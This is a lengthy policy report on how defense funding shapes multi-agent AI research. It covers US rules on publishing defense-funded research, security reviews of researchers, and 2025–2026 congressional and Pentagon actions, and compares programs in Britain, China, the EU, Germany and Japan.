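Supporters of defense funding can reply that team research is useful whoever pays for it. Oregon State University suggests that OFFSET's methods could help fight wildfires, deliver packages and respond to disasters. UMBC expects ArtIAMAS to improve AI in other fields, and its researchers plan to publish their fundamental research. Research on the Dec-POMDP has moved in the other direction, from an NSF grant to an Air Force one, because a team of robots poses the same mathematical problem in a warehouse as on a battlefield.

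The reply is convincing when one organization owns the machines or the owners have already agreed on a goal. Some methods are useful even without such an agreement, because an agent that bargains still has to act on incomplete information and guess what others believe. These are the main difficulties in Dec-POMDPs and ASIST.

Package delivery shows the limits of team models. Julie Adams, who worked on OFFSET at Oregon State, points out that delivery drones make business sense only if one person can be responsible for a very large number of them. OFFSET's results are directly relevant to a company with that problem. But if two competing companies send their drones over the same street, neither company's supervisor can choose a play for both fleets. The companies need a rule about whose drones give way that each has reason to follow, and a team model cannot show whether they would follow it.

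## Rules on publishing defense-funded research

Delivery companies and rescue services can use defense-funded research on robot teams only if the researchers are free to publish it, which they usually are. A professor who proves a theorem with a MURI grant can post the paper without asking anyone, but an engineer who adapts the theorem to a military drone may need written permission to publish. Whether researchers need permission depends mainly on whether the government counts the work as "fundamental research", a category that dates from 1985. The DoD has had a common policy for checking researchers' foreign ties since 2023, and it tightened its rules in 2026.

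### The 1985 directive

In the early 1980s, US officials worried that the Soviet bloc was collecting American research for military use. A 1982 study sponsored by the DoD and NSF concluded that a significant amount of technology had reached the Soviet Union but that open university science had contributed little. In 1985, President Reagan signed National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), the *National Policy on the Transfer of Scientific, Technical and Engineering Information*. DARPA still cites the directive in its calls for proposals.

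NSDD-189 defines fundamental research as basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share broadly. It excludes proprietary research and industrial development, design and production. The definition is partly circular, because research qualifies if people usually publish work of that kind. If a university agrees to keep a project's results private, the project may no longer count as fundamental research.

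An agency that wants to control fundamental research for security reasons must classify it. The agency should decide whether to classify the research before making an award and check again periodically. It may not restrict unclassified fundamental research "except as provided in applicable U.S. Statutes". This exception matters because export controls rest on statutes. *Continuing debate over science and secrecy*, an article in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, warned that the directive and its cover memorandum contained a loophole.

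Agencies did not always follow the policy. After the September 11 attacks in 2001, researchers complained of growing restrictions on unclassified work. In 2008, Under Secretary of Defense John Young told the military services and defense agencies not to impose security restrictions on unclassified fundamental research, according to FAS's *DoD Renounces Security Restrictions on Unclassified Research*.

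### Five questions before publication

A research group can find out whether it may publish a result by answering these questions:

1. **Is the work classified?** If so, only people with a security clearance and a need to know may see it. University research on multi-agent theory is rarely classified.
2. **Does the work count as fundamental research?** The DoD normally decides by budget code and place, as the table below shows.
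3. **What does the award require?** A standard clause in DoD contracts bars the contractor from releasing unclassified information about the work without the contracting officer's approval. The clause makes exceptions for information that is already public and for projects that the officer has determined in writing to be fundamental research. In the version that dates from 2016, contractors must ask at least ten business days in advance.
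4. **Does the result contain controlled unclassified information (CUI)?** This is government information that is not secret but whose handling and release are restricted, such as certain technical data about a weapon. A group that receives CUI must keep it on approved computers and out of its papers.
5. **Do export controls apply?** The International Traffic in Arms Regulations cover military items, and the Export Administration Regulations cover civilian items that may have military uses. Both cover technical information as well as goods. Explaining a controlled technology to a foreign student in Ohio can count as an export.

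The Department of Defense's fiscal 2026 call, *Multidisciplinary Research Program of the University Research Initiative (MURI)*, explains the test for the second question, which comes from a 2010 memorandum.

| Source of the money | Work on a university campus | Work elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Basic research (6.1) | Fundamental | Fundamental |
| Applied research (6.2) | Fundamental | Not fundamental |
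| Technology development and prototypes (6.3 and 6.4) | Not fundamental | Not fundamental |

The same applied project can therefore count as fundamental research at a university but be restricted at a company. The DoD makes an exception in "rare and exceptional" cases, when a university's applied research is likely to reveal how well a military system performs or to disclose a manufacturing technology that is unique and critical to defense. Even then, the DoD and the university must have recorded the restrictions in the award.

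COGR, an association of research universities, has interpreted NSDD-189 to mean that export controls do not apply to fundamental research at universities, so foreign students can take part. But the export regulations exempt only results that the researchers are free to publish. A group that gives its sponsor the power to block a paper can lose this exemption, even if the sponsor never uses the power. The group must then check whether its work is on a control list. Most algorithms are not, but the list of military items has for years included flight-control systems that let drones swarm.

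### One group, two awards

Suppose a professor and three students, one of them from abroad, have an algorithm that lets robots reassign tasks when some robots fail. They could develop it with a 6.1 grant or as a subcontractor for a company building a military drone with 6.3 money.

| | 6.1 grant | Subcontract for the drone |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Fundamental | Not fundamental |
| Foreign student | Can normally take part | May need an export license |
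| Data | The group's own simulations | The drone's radio range and failure rates, marked as CUI |
| Paper and code | The group posts them when they are ready | The company must get the contracting officer's approval |
| Doctoral thesis | Public | May have to leave out a chapter |

Suppose the group discovers that its algorithm fails when more than a fifth of the robots lose contact. Under the grant, this is a theorem that other researchers can try to improve, but under the subcontract it may be a weakness of a particular aircraft, and an opponent who read the paper would know how many radios to jam. The contracting officer would have a good reason to refuse permission to publish. A sensible compromise would be to publish the theorem with invented numbers and withhold the measurements.

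The group may be able to avoid the problem by having the company test the drone under restrictions while the university does fundamental research on the algorithm. The DoD allows this under MURI's terms, but the company has to describe the arrangement in its proposal and confirm that both sides consider the university's part fundamental. A professor who first asks about publication after signing has much less bargaining power.

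### The publication terms of DICE

DARPA expects researchers in DICE, its program on large groups of AI agents without a central coordinator, to release most of their work as public papers and open-source code. Teams that plan to keep something private must explain why in their proposals. All teams must also deliver lecture slides or notes on the new research, which could help bring it into university courses. DARPA will keep "government purpose rights" in everything the teams deliver, so the government can use the code and let its contractors use it for government work. An open-source license gives similar freedom to everyone else, including foreign armed forces.

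DARPA expects some awards to require its permission before a team publishes "any information or results relative to the program", because some of the research could reveal the performance of military systems or critical manufacturing methods. The restriction covers everything a team learns in the program. Under such an award, even a theorem about voting among unreliable agents would need permission, although it reveals nothing about a weapon.

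DARPA says it bases its expectation partly on who is likely to apply, such as universities or industry. A university could therefore be free to publish while a company working on the same problem is not. If the two formed a team, neither could know what it might publish until they had agreed on how to divide the work.

The competing teams, which develop the methods of coordination and control, will do only unclassified work. The testing team will also handle controlled unclassified information, and DARPA will reject its proposal without further evaluation if it can't show that it can protect this information. The competing teams need only Level 1 of the department's cybersecurity certification, which consists of 15 basic safeguards, while the testing team needs Level 2, which consists of 110 requirements. The stricter requirement favors organizations that already do restricted work, so they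 are more likely to write the missions and thereby decide what counts as success.

Because DARPA won't release the last-phase missions that contain CUI, part of the evidence will be hard to check. If a team wins on a restricted mission, other researchers can read its paper and run its code on the public missions, but they can't repeat the test it won or tell whether the mission happened to suit the team's method. The public leaderboard in month 30 should partly remedy this by giving outsiders some results to compare with their own.

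### MATHBAC and MURI

DARPA's MATHBAC program funds research on the mathematics of communication between agents. DARPA does not expect to place any restrictions on publishing work from awards it considers fundamental research. Applicants say whether they think their work qualifies, but DARPA alone decides. If it wants to fund a proposal that does not qualify, the team can either change the work so that it qualifies or accept restrictions.

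| | MURI | MATHBAC | DICE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type of award | Grants, and for the Army also cooperative agreements | Other transaction agreements for research | Contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions |
| Expected status | Fundamental | Fundamental, with possible exceptions | Some fundamental, some not |
| Permission to publish | Not needed for unclassified fundamental research | Needed only if the award is not fundamental | Needed for some awards |

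MURI offers the most certainty about publication because it is funded with 6.1 (basic research) money and only universities can receive it. A student who starts a five-year doctorate on a MURI grant can be fairly sure of being able to publish the thesis. On a DICE team, the student needs to read the award first to see whether its terms restrict publication.

These terms can also affect what researchers choose to study. A MATHBAC team that wants to publish freely has a reason to remove military details from its plan and keep the work general. They could therefore push theorists away from military applications, the opposite of what critics of defense funding usually expect. But this would also leave the applications to companies and laboratories whose work the public can't see.

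### The security review of researchers

In June 2023, the DoD told all its agencies to review the foreign ties of researchers before funding fundamental research. The policy implements a presidential memorandum from the first Trump administration, and Crowell's *New US Department of Defense Policy Imposes Security Reviews* explains that each agency can design its own process. For MURI, the process has these steps:

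1. **Selection.** Scientific reviewers choose a proposal on its merits before the security review begins.
2. **Disclosure.** The leading researchers list their positions, other funding and outside affiliations.
3. **Comparison.** Officials check these lists against public and commercial information. They look for ties to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea, including money, patents and links to government-connected institutions, and use a decision matrix to judge the risk.
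4. **Mitigation.** If officials find a problem, the university can try to reduce the risk, for example by having a researcher give up an outside post.
5. **Decision.** The DoD can refuse the award if the university can't or won't reduce the risk. The university can ask the office of the under secretary for research to reconsider.

In two cases, Congress bars DoD funding outright, with no option to mitigate the risk. The DoD can't fund a university that hosts a Confucius Institute, a cultural center funded by the Chinese government. It also can't fund a project if one of the lead researchers is in a "malign foreign talent recruitment program", which a foreign government uses to acquire research from abroad.

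The review continues after the award. A university that learns of a new problem must report it within five business days, and the government then has 30 business days to respond. If the university hears nothing, it may assume that the government sees no threat.

The Air Force's research office states that nationality and citizenship play no part in its reviews. These reviews mainly cover senior people, so most doctoral students never go through them. DARPA uses a similar review for fundamental research agreements in MATHBAC and assesses the senior researchers separately from the science. In DICE, it requires disclosure forms from applicants for cooperative agreements and other transactions, but not for ordinary contracts.

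### What Congress found in 2025

In September 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party argued that these reviews had failed. Its report, *Fox in the Henhouse*, identified about 1,400 papers from June 2023 to June 2025 that acknowledged DoD support and involved Chinese institutions. The papers drew on more than 300 DoD grants. More than 700 of them had partners in what the committee calls China's defense research and industrial base, which includes many civilian universities with military ties.

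At least two of the committee's examples concern multi-agent AI or related mathematics. A 2025 paper on sequential decisions had co-authors in Texas and Arizona and at two Chinese universities, Shanghai Jiao Tong and Beihang. An ONR grant for "Attack-Resilient Mission Planning for Swarms of Autonomous Systems" helped fund it. The US government had put Beihang on a trade restriction list in 2001 because of its work on rockets and unmanned aircraft. ONR's international branch helped fund a second example, a 2023 paper on coordinating robot swarms that also had a co-author at Beihang.

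The first example shows how hard such cases are to judge. The grant's title is plainly military, but the paper deals with Markov decision processes, which are single-agent models related to the Dec-POMDP. The committee lists electronic warfare and cyber defense among the possible uses of these models. Engineers also use them to manage warehouses and schedule repairs. The grant's title shows what the Navy hoped to gain, but it doesn't show how much the Chinese co-authors learned that they couldn't have read in a textbook.

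The committee's totals have similar limits. Critics of this method point out that a shared byline is weak evidence of how closely people worked together, and that an author may have changed jobs before the paper appeared. The committee notes that many of the grants predate the papers it examined. It does not give the total number of DoD-funded papers, so 1,400 could be a large or a small share.

The House Select Committee on China's press release, *New Investigative Report Uncovers Billions in Taxpayer Money* (2025), reports about 800 papers with defense partners and $2.5 billion in funding. If that sum covers roughly 300 grants, the average is about $8 million each. The joint papers can hardly have cost that much, so the total probably includes the full value of every grant that any of them acknowledged.

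The evidence about the DoD's procedures is stronger. The committee reports that the DoD did not monitor grants after awarding them, even when it had required a university to reduce a risk. Agencies didn't share their assessments, even though two of them could be reviewing the same professor. The DoD's Section 1286 list of problematic foreign institutions included only six Chinese defense laboratories, although an Air Force institute had identified dozens.

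### New limits in 2025 and 2026

The defense authorization law for fiscal 2025 already prohibits DoD-funded research in collaboration with institutions on the Section 1286 list. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, proposed the SAFE Research Act, which would bar DoD from funding universities that partner with a wider range of Chinese and other foreign institutions.

The Department of War updated its decision matrix in 2026 and refers to a January 7 memorandum on new security measures. According to the House Select Committee on China's *ICYMI* (2026), the department will no longer give fundamental research awards to companies on a list of Chinese military companies operating in the United States. It will also share risk reviews among its agencies, develop automated vetting, and assess the damage in selected cases from the committee's reports.

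Sharing the reviews addresses one of the committee's main complaints. The ban on awards is narrower than it may appear, because the committee worried mostly about American professors who write papers with Chinese partners, not about grants to Chinese companies.

In August 2026, the department ordered 30 universities to audit their research partners (Bennet, 2026, *DOW Orders Research Partner Audits From 30 Universities*). Universities that did not comply risked losing federal funding (Peck, 2026, *Academic institutions sever foreign research ties to comply with Pentagon order*). On October 19, the department announced that all 30 had cut ties with institutions of concern, taking more than 80 actions to end relationships. It praised seven universities for doing more than the minimum. More audits may follow (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon threatens universities that have ties to 'foreign entities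 of concern'*).

### Effects on collaboration, topics and publication

The audits are the clearest evidence that the rules change behavior. Thirty universities took more than 80 actions in about two months. But an "action" could mean closing a joint institute or canceling an agreement unused for years, so the number is a poor measure of lost research. Several universities had ended joint programs with Chinese schools under political pressure before the audits began, according to The Republic's *Pentagon-funded research at colleges has aided the Chinese military*.

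There is less evidence about how the rules affect researchers' choices of topic and funder. In *Caught in the Crossfire* (2023), Yu Xie and colleagues surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese descent at US universities. Of those who had received federal grants, 45 percent said they wanted to avoid applying for more. If they followed through, many would have to find other funders or drop expensive projects. But the survey took place after a series of federal prosecutions of academics and before the DoD's 2023 policy. It measured fear of the government in general, and intentions rather than actions. People with strong feelings may also have been more likely to answer.

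There appear to be no public figures on how often the DoD refuses permission to publish, how long it takes to answer, or how much it asks authors to remove. Researchers are only beginning to collect data on the related question of foreign influence. In September 2026, Rice University announced an NSF grant for the first national survey of research security.

### The case for restriction and the universities' reply

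The best argument for limiting collaboration is that people learn more from working together than from reading a finished paper. A partner learns which approaches failed, how to tune the software and what the group plans to try next. The committee cites a Duke University laboratory that worked on an "invisibility cloak" with Air Force money. A doctoral student there encouraged work with a Chinese laboratory and allegedly passed on unpublished research. Duke lost patent opportunities and could not be first to publish some of its own findings. Chinese state media later reported mass production of related materials for stealth.

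The committee also points out that such transfers often happen within fundamental research and probably break no export or secrecy rules. If so, better enforcement of the old rules would not stop them. Giordano and DiEuliis (2026), in *Fortifying Technologic Innovation in National Defense*, support the new measures and argue that security and innovation are equally important to national defense.

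Universities reply that openness is a source of military strength. Other researchers find errors in published work, build on it and train students with it, and American laboratories depend on talent from abroad. The 1982 study found that open science was a minor route for technology to reach the Soviet Union, which supports part of the universities' case. The Department of Defense called open international collaboration "invaluable" for keeping its research advantage in an undated presentation. The government can still classify dangerous results.

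The Soviet comparison has become weaker because American universities work with Chinese ones far more than they did with Soviet ones. But in the theory of multi-agent AI, a ban on Chinese co-authors would achieve little if the Americans still published the same theorem, since the Chinese military could read it. Such a ban makes more sense for work with robots or large software systems, where much of the knowledge never gets into a paper. Stopping publication would protect a theorem better, but it would also keep it from allies, companies and rescue services.

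### What the public record leaves out

Restrictions on publication also make it harder to judge how defense money affects the field. Suppose the DoD funds 100 papers on team games and 100 on zero-sum games, then blocks 10 of the team-game papers and 40 of the zero-sum papers because the zero-sum papers more often involve weapons. Someone who counted the published papers would find 90 on team games and 60 on zero-sum games, and would conclude that the department prefers to fund research on cooperation, although it funded equal numbers of both.

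Nobody outside the government can tell whether the real numbers are close to these. The bias is probably small for MURI, where researchers rarely need permission to publish, and could be much larger for prototypes and company contracts. Other losses are even harder to detect. A professor may decline an award because of its terms, a foreign student may join a different laboratory, or an author may delete a paragraph before asking for approval.

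The DoD could reduce this uncertainty without revealing secrets. For each program, it could publish how many awards require permission to publish, how many papers researchers submitted for review, how many it approved and how long the reviews took. DICE would be a good place to start, because DARPA expects to make both open and restricted awards for work on the same problem.

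## Defense funding outside the United States

A professor with a US basic research grant can publish a theorem about robot teams without asking anyone, while a British researcher on a standard defense contract can usually publish it but must first give the government nine weeks' notice. Arrangements in China, the European Union, Germany and Japan also differ in who sets the research problem, what researchers may publish and what kind of game the research models. The British arrangements are by far the best documented.

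### ALADDIN

The best-documented British program on multi-agent AI, ALADDIN (Autonomous Learning Agents for Decentralised Data and Information Networks), ran from October 2005 to March 2011, according to the University of Southampton's *ALADDIN*. BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms maker, and the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council (EPSRC), a civilian public body, funded it without money from the defense ministry. BAE Systems (2010) puts the total at £5.5 million, about the size of one MURI award, and counts over 80 papers and around 60 research fellows and doctoral students at four universities.

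The company and the academics had worked together before. In *Organised chaos*, Excell traces ALADDIN to an earlier project called Argus, whose industrial partners wanted agents for surveillance, air traffic control and scheduling engine repairs. Nick Jennings of Southampton, who led ALADDIN, said it was about ten times as large as Argus. The money therefore expanded an existing line of research.

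ALADDIN's researchers applied their work to disasters. *The ALADDIN Project*, by Adams, Field and colleagues, describes simulations of an earthquake and a burning building, and a real network of weather sensors on England's south coast that often lost data. The paper also describes a disaster as having several "stakeholders with different aims", such as the police, fire and ambulance services. This resembles the case of the two robots with different owners, which DICE and MATHBAC leave out.

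Such services can share scarce vehicles by auction, and ALADDIN's researchers studied what happens when several auctions close at the same time. Suppose a fire commander needs only one ambulance and values it at 10. Two ambulances are sold in separate auctions, and the highest bidder in each pays the second-highest bid. In each auction, the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 10.

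In a single auction of this kind, the commander should bid the true value, 10. But a commander who bids 10 in both auctions wins two ambulances, pays an average of 5 for each and gains nothing. Bidding 5 in both is better, because the commander then gets at least one ambulance three times in four, which is worth 7.5 on average, and pays an average of 2.5 in total, for a gain of 5. Bidding the true value is no longer the best policy, and the market's designer has to allow for that.

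The project also studied which agents should work together. In *An Anytime Algorithm for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation*, Rahwan, Ramchurn and Jennings (2014) start with a value for what each possible group could achieve and look for the division into groups with the highest total. The number of possible divisions grows from 15 for four agents to about 5 × 10²⁰ for 27.

Their algorithm avoids most of the search by setting an upper limit on the value of each type of division. For example, the best single vehicle might be worth 2, the best pair 7, the best trio 8 and all four together 9.

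| Group sizes | Possible divisions | Ceiling on the total |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 9 |
| 3 + 1 | 4 | 8 + 2 = 10 |
| 2 + 2 | 3 | 7 + 7 = 14 |
| 2 + 1 + 1 | 6 | 7 + 2 + 2 = 11 |
| 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 2 + 2 + 2 + 2 = 8 |

The program starts with the three divisions into two pairs, which have the highest possible value. If the best of them is worth 12, no other kind of division can match it, and the program can stop after checking 3 of the 15 divisions. With 27 agents, Rahwan and colleagues found the best division in 0.175 percent of the time that the fastest earlier algorithm needed. If the program has to stop early, it can still report how far its answer might be from the best one.

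Maximizing the total is a team objective, and it does not specify how a fire service and an ambulance service would share the credit or the cost. ALADDIN thus produced both mixed-motive and team research.

When the project ended, BAE announced plans to apply the results to combat management systems, groups of drones and the detection of terrorist threats from social media. It also reported eight patents, in areas including "weapon-threat assignment", the problem of deciding which weapon should engage which incoming threat. This problem is mathematically similar to deciding which ambulance should go to which casualty. Adams and colleagues name military command and control as a related use, but a reader who saw only the rescue simulations could easily miss the military purpose. Official statistics would also count EPSRC's contribution as civilian research.

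ALADDIN is some evidence against the idea that an arms maker's money leads to research on combat. BAE seems to have cared more about getting general methods early than about the example application in the papers. A civilian partner may also have helped keep the work away from combat, though nobody knows what BAE would have funded alone.

### The defense laboratory's drone swarm

Britain's Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), part of the Ministry of Defence, has set much narrower problems. In a 2016 competition called "Many Drones Make Light Work", it sought ways for one operator to manage a swarm of 10 to 20 or more drones. The Centre for Defence Enterprise's *Competition document* (2016) lists the missions, including tracking people and vehicles, watching an area and relaying communications.

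The document also set terms that practically excluded theorists. The ministry would not fund "purely generic swarming models or algorithms" or doctoral projects, which could not fit into a first phase of at most six months. Projects could cost up to £100,000, and the ministry would review everything they delivered.

A group of companies and Durham University, led by Blue Bear Systems Research, won the £2.5 million contract for the last phase in January 2019. Dstl's *Swarming drones concept flies closer to reality* reports that the group flew 20 drones of five types together. Like DARPA's OFFSET, the project treated the swarm as a team with one commander, and it tested equipment more than it contributed to theory.

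### Cyber defense and a free simulator

Dstl has had a more direct effect on academic research through its Autonomous Resilient Cyber Defence project, which pays for AI agents that protect computer networks. Much of this work uses CybORG, an open-source simulator that began at Australia's defense science agency. Five allied countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) use it for public contests called CAGE challenges.

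Dstl funded *Canaries and Whistles* (Hicks, Mavroudis and colleagues, 2023), which describes an entry in the third contest. In that contest, 18 drones provide a communication network after a disaster, and a supplier has secretly put malware on all of them. At each step there is a 5 percent chance that the malware activates on a random drone, takes it over and starts to spread, flood the network, block messages or listen in.

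Each drone has its own defending agent, which sees only its own state and its neighborhood. The agent can try to retake an infected drone. Each attempt has a 75 percent chance of success and uses a tenth of the bandwidth of every drone along the route. Careless use of this action can therefore block the messages the defense is meant to protect. Drones can also send their neighbors 16-bit messages. Letting the agents learn what to send would increase the number of choices at each step from 56 to 65,592.

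The team loses a point for every message that fails, so scores run from 0 down to −9,000 over 500 steps. Canary, a strategy that Hicks and colleagues designed by hand, was the best of 12 entries. Agents that learned by trial and error did worse until the researchers gave them better information, let them train alongside Canary and adjusted their rewards. A mixed group of hand-designed and learning agents then beat all previous results.

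The malware switches at random among six fixed behaviors and never learns from the defenders, so the contest, like the StarCraft tests, looks adversarial but is close to a team game. The simulator's designers made that choice, and every contestant inherited it. A defense agency can thus influence researchers who never receive its grants by giving away a simulator. Researchers also had few alternatives. Hicks and colleagues counted at least 16 simulators for automated cyber defense, but only two supported several learning agents, and of those only CybORG's latest contest was about defending.

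The program's aim has also become more ambitious. *Towards a Generalisable Cyber Defence Agent for Real-World Computer Networks* (2025) reports that Dstl, DARPA and Canada's defense department formalized a joint effort in 2024 to achieve fully autonomous cyber defense. It also describes a newer contest where five agents each protect part of a network. Most of the work still concerns single agents. *Building Better Environments for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2026), which credits Dstl's project with four more simulators, leaves multi-agent versions to future work.

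### British rules on publication

These papers are all openly available. The money often came through other organizations. The consulting firm Frazer-Nash paid for *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Maritime Operational Technology Cyber Security* (2024) on Dstl's behalf. *Beyond Rewards in Reinforcement Learning for Cyber Defence* (2026) received funding from Dstl and the National Cyber Security Centre.

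Britain has no exact equivalent of the American "fundamental research" category, but the defense ministry's standard research clause, *DEFCON 705* (2021), lets contractors publish results from work at the lowest security level, OFFICIAL. They must first give written notice and wait 45 business days. The ministry can object only "exceptionally" and on grounds of national interest. If it does not reply in time, the contractor may publish.

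Under a restricted US contract, silence would have the opposite effect. Nine weeks is still a long time in machine learning, where researchers often finish papers days before the conference deadline. The ministry does not appear to publish how often it objects.

Dstl's *Access defence science and technology research* (2024) says the laboratory tries to publish in open journals "wherever possible". A repository called Athena holds other reports for approved readers in government, industry and universities. Dstl also screens everyone who does research for it, including fundamental research, whereas the American reviews mainly cover senior researchers.

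### The Alan Turing Institute

In July 2025, Peter Kyle, then Britain's technology secretary, wrote to the Alan Turing Institute, the national center for AI and data science, and told it to "prioritise defence, national security and sovereign capabilities" under leaders who reflected that focus (Villegas, 2025, *Technology secretary demands national AI institute focus on defence*). The institute had worked mostly on subjects such as health and the environment. The letter also linked the institute's future public funding to the change, according to the BBC's *Minister tells Turing AI institute to focus on defence*.

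The institute agreed within six weeks. Times Higher Education's *Turing to ‘step up’ defence work after government pressure* (2025) adds that employees had accused Kyle of threatening to withdraw its funding. Chief executive Jean Innes announced in September that she would leave, and Kyle lost the science post in a reshuffle the same month. The policy continued without them, and Computer Weekly's *Alan Turing Institute refocuses on security following Peter Kyle intervention* reports that the institute removed 78 projects from its portfolio.

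The Alan Turing Institute's new program in October 2025 still covered health and the environment as well as defense and national security, according to Claridge's *Turing Institute launches new science and innovation programme* (2025). But UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public research funder, wanted more focus. Reviewers in UKRI's *Review to help shape next phase of The Alan Turing Institute* praised the institute's science, called its value for money unsatisfactory, and recommended a single mission with "national resilience, security and defence at its core". By November 2026, another review had found "positive progress" on value for money, according to Times Higher Education's *Alan Turing Institute making progress on ‘value for money’* (2026).

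This is the clearest case of steering among the countries compared here. The government stated what it wanted and what the institute could lose, and the institute changed its program within months. The pressure came from the science ministry, not the defense ministry, so it would not appear in statistics on defense funding.

However, the number of projects, 78, is a poor measure of the effect. The institute had already begun to replace many small projects with a few large ones, and The Stack reports that the affected projects would be "closed, completed or spun out", so some may have moved to a university. The effect on multi-agent research is unknown because there is no public breakdown by subject. Multi-agent research may even have gained, because the institute already worked on defending networks with AI. *Entity-based Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Cyber Defence* (2024), which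 predates the letter, acknowledges money from Dstl and from GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency.

### China's swarm intelligence and game confrontation

China's cabinet, the State Council, issued a national AI plan in July 2017, translated in DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017). According to Revista IDEES, the plan's priorities for basic theory include swarm intelligence and "autonomous collaboration and decision-making". In 2018 the education ministry passed the plan on to universities in its own document, which CSET translated as *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education*. Chinese researchers thus learn the state's preferred subjects from the top of government, in much broader terms than a MURI topic uses.

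The Chinese term *qunti zhineng*, translated as "swarm intelligence", covers people solving problems together online as well as drones. In *Crowd Intelligence in AI 2.0 Era* (2017), Li Wei and colleagues discuss crowdsourcing and open-source software. One of them, Wang Huaimin, worked at the Chinese military's National University of Defense Technology (NUDT). Volunteers on a software project have their own reasons to contribute, so at least part of this research deals with mixed motives. The national plan also calls for AI to support military command, war gaming and weapons, and *qunti zhineng* can include research on these uses as well as on online collaboration.

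A second field, "intelligent game confrontation" (*zhineng boyi duikang*), focuses more explicitly on opponents. It combines game theory with reinforcement learning and tests its methods on poker, video games and military simulations. Yuan Weilin and colleagues at NUDT compared these methods in a 2022 survey in *Computer Science*, a publicly available Chinese journal. Much of the theory they draw on is the regret minimization that the University of Alberta developed for poker.

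*Method for making multi-attribute decisions in wargames by combining intuitionistic fuzzy numbers* (2021) is an example of the more applied work. The program rates the threat from each enemy piece on several scales, combines the ratings, and builds the result into the reward its own side learns from. In simulations, it did better than reinforcement learning alone. But the method was partly meant to fix a low win rate against opponents that follow fixed rules, and such opponents are much easier to beat than ones that adapt.

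The field's name may make military interest seem to shape the framing more than it does, since company laboratories chose similar games. It would be stronger evidence of military influence if researchers at NUDT studied fewer mixed-motive problems than comparable groups at civilian Chinese universities, but no published count seems to compare them.

It is also impossible to say what share of the work is open. Chinese institutions check papers for state secrets before publication and do not report how many they hold back. Funding lines are incomplete evidence because a paper from a military university may name only the National Natural Science Foundation of China, a civilian body. Affiliations can mislead too. In *Picking Flowers, Making Honey* (2018), Alex Joske of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute found that some Chinese military scientists working abroad listed civilian-sounding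 institutes as their affiliations. Readers can tell from the open papers that the field is large and technically up to date, but not what the military asked for.

### The European Union's two budgets

The European Union has funded military and civilian research separately. The European Defence Fund has almost €8 billion for 2021 to 2027, about a third of it for research. The European Commission sets the fund's topics each year with representatives of the member states, and a team normally needs organizations from at least three countries. This favors large industrial groups over small academic teams. The fund's founding regulation excludes lethal autonomous weapons that do not allow meaningful human control over decisions to attack, except for some defensive systems.

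EuroSWARM, a small multi-agent project, preceded the fund. Cranfield University in Britain led it for the European Defence Agency in 2016 and 2017, with partners in France, Sweden and Greece. They studied how a mixed group of sensor vehicles should divide up tasks, combine what they detect and move together. The project treated the vehicles as a team, as most American work on swarms does. The Defence Fund's 2022 call continued in the same direction with a topic on swarms and crewed vehicles under water.

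Participants in European Defence Fund projects own the results, and the fund has no general rule requiring them to publish. Horizon Europe, the EU's much larger civilian program, requires open access to papers but limits research to civil applications. A European theorist who wants to work on coordination and publish freely therefore has good reason to apply to Horizon Europe.

The EU's division between civilian and military research funding may not last. In January 2024, the European Commission set out three options for "dual-use" research, which has both civilian and military applications: keep the present rules and coordinate better, lift the civilian limit in parts of the next program, or create a separate fund. In July 2025, it proposed a €175 billion successor to Horizon for 2028 to 2034 that would not be exclusively civilian. Parliament and the member states have to approve the change.

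Supporters can point to problems like ALADDIN's, where the same algorithm serves ambulances and weapons, so paying for it twice wastes money. Opponents worry that military relevance will bring security checks and restrictions on foreign partners to projects that never needed them. For theorists, it matters most whether dual-use remains only a possibility or starts to help applicants win grants. If reviewers give credit for military uses, applicants will have a reason to add them, as Widder and colleagues argue American researchers already do.

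### Germany's civil clauses

Dual-use rules would also create a problem for German universities that have promised to do only civilian research. The University of Bremen adopted the first of these "civil clauses" in 1986, and about 70 universities now have one. Some are a sentence in the university's charter, while others come with a committee that reviews doubtful projects.

A civil clause is easiest to apply when the funder is a defense ministry and hardest when the research is general. If a committee rejects money from the German armed forces for a theorem about robot teams, the researchers can prove the same theorem with a civilian grant, and any army can read the result. The clause may therefore change a project's funders and partners but not its subject. It could matter more later, when a sponsor wants help applying the theorem to a particular drone.

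There seems to be no study comparing research topics at German universities with and without a civil clause, which would be the obvious test. German universities as a group have not been closed to military money. In 2013, the newspaper *Süddeutsche Zeitung* and the broadcaster NDR reported that 22 German universities and institutes had received over $10 million from the US defense department since 2000.

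The German state of Bremen has required its universities to have a civil clause since 2015. North Rhine-Westphalia removed a similar requirement in 2019, and Bavaria banned civil clauses in 2024. Both sides of the debate appeal to academic freedom. Supporters of Bavaria's ban argue that a university should not stop its professors from working on defense, while defenders of the clauses reply that a university may decide the purpose of its own work.

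### Japan's Science Council and the defense ministry

Japan offers better evidence on whether resistance works, because its defense ministry has published the number of applications to its research fund. The Science Council of Japan, which represents the country's researchers, rejected military research in 1950 and 1967. In 2015, the ministry's procurement agency opened the fund to support basic research on topics the agency chose. The fund grew from ¥300 million in 2015 to about ¥11 billion in 2017.

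In March 2017, the Council reaffirmed its earlier statements and said that the fund had many problems. It objected mainly to the agency's staff monitoring projects as they progressed. Secrecy was less of a concern because the agency promised that researchers could publish their results. The Council asked universities to set up their own reviews of applications for such funding, and several universities told their researchers not to apply.

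| Year | Applications from universities |
|---|---|
| 2015 | 58 |
| 2016 | 23 |
| 2017 | 22 |
| 2018 | 12 |
| 2024 | 44 |

The number fell by almost four-fifths in three years, while the fund grew more than thirtyfold. But most of the decline came in 2016, before the Council's statement. Some applicants may have given up after the first year, when the agency funded only nine of 109 proposals from all types of organization. The public argument had also begun by then, so the statement may have expressed a reluctance that was already widespread.

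The recovery by 2024 suggests that the resistance depended on circumstances. Japan had grown more worried about its security, and the Council's position had softened somewhat. In 2022, its president acknowledged that it was no longer practical to separate military from civilian technologies.

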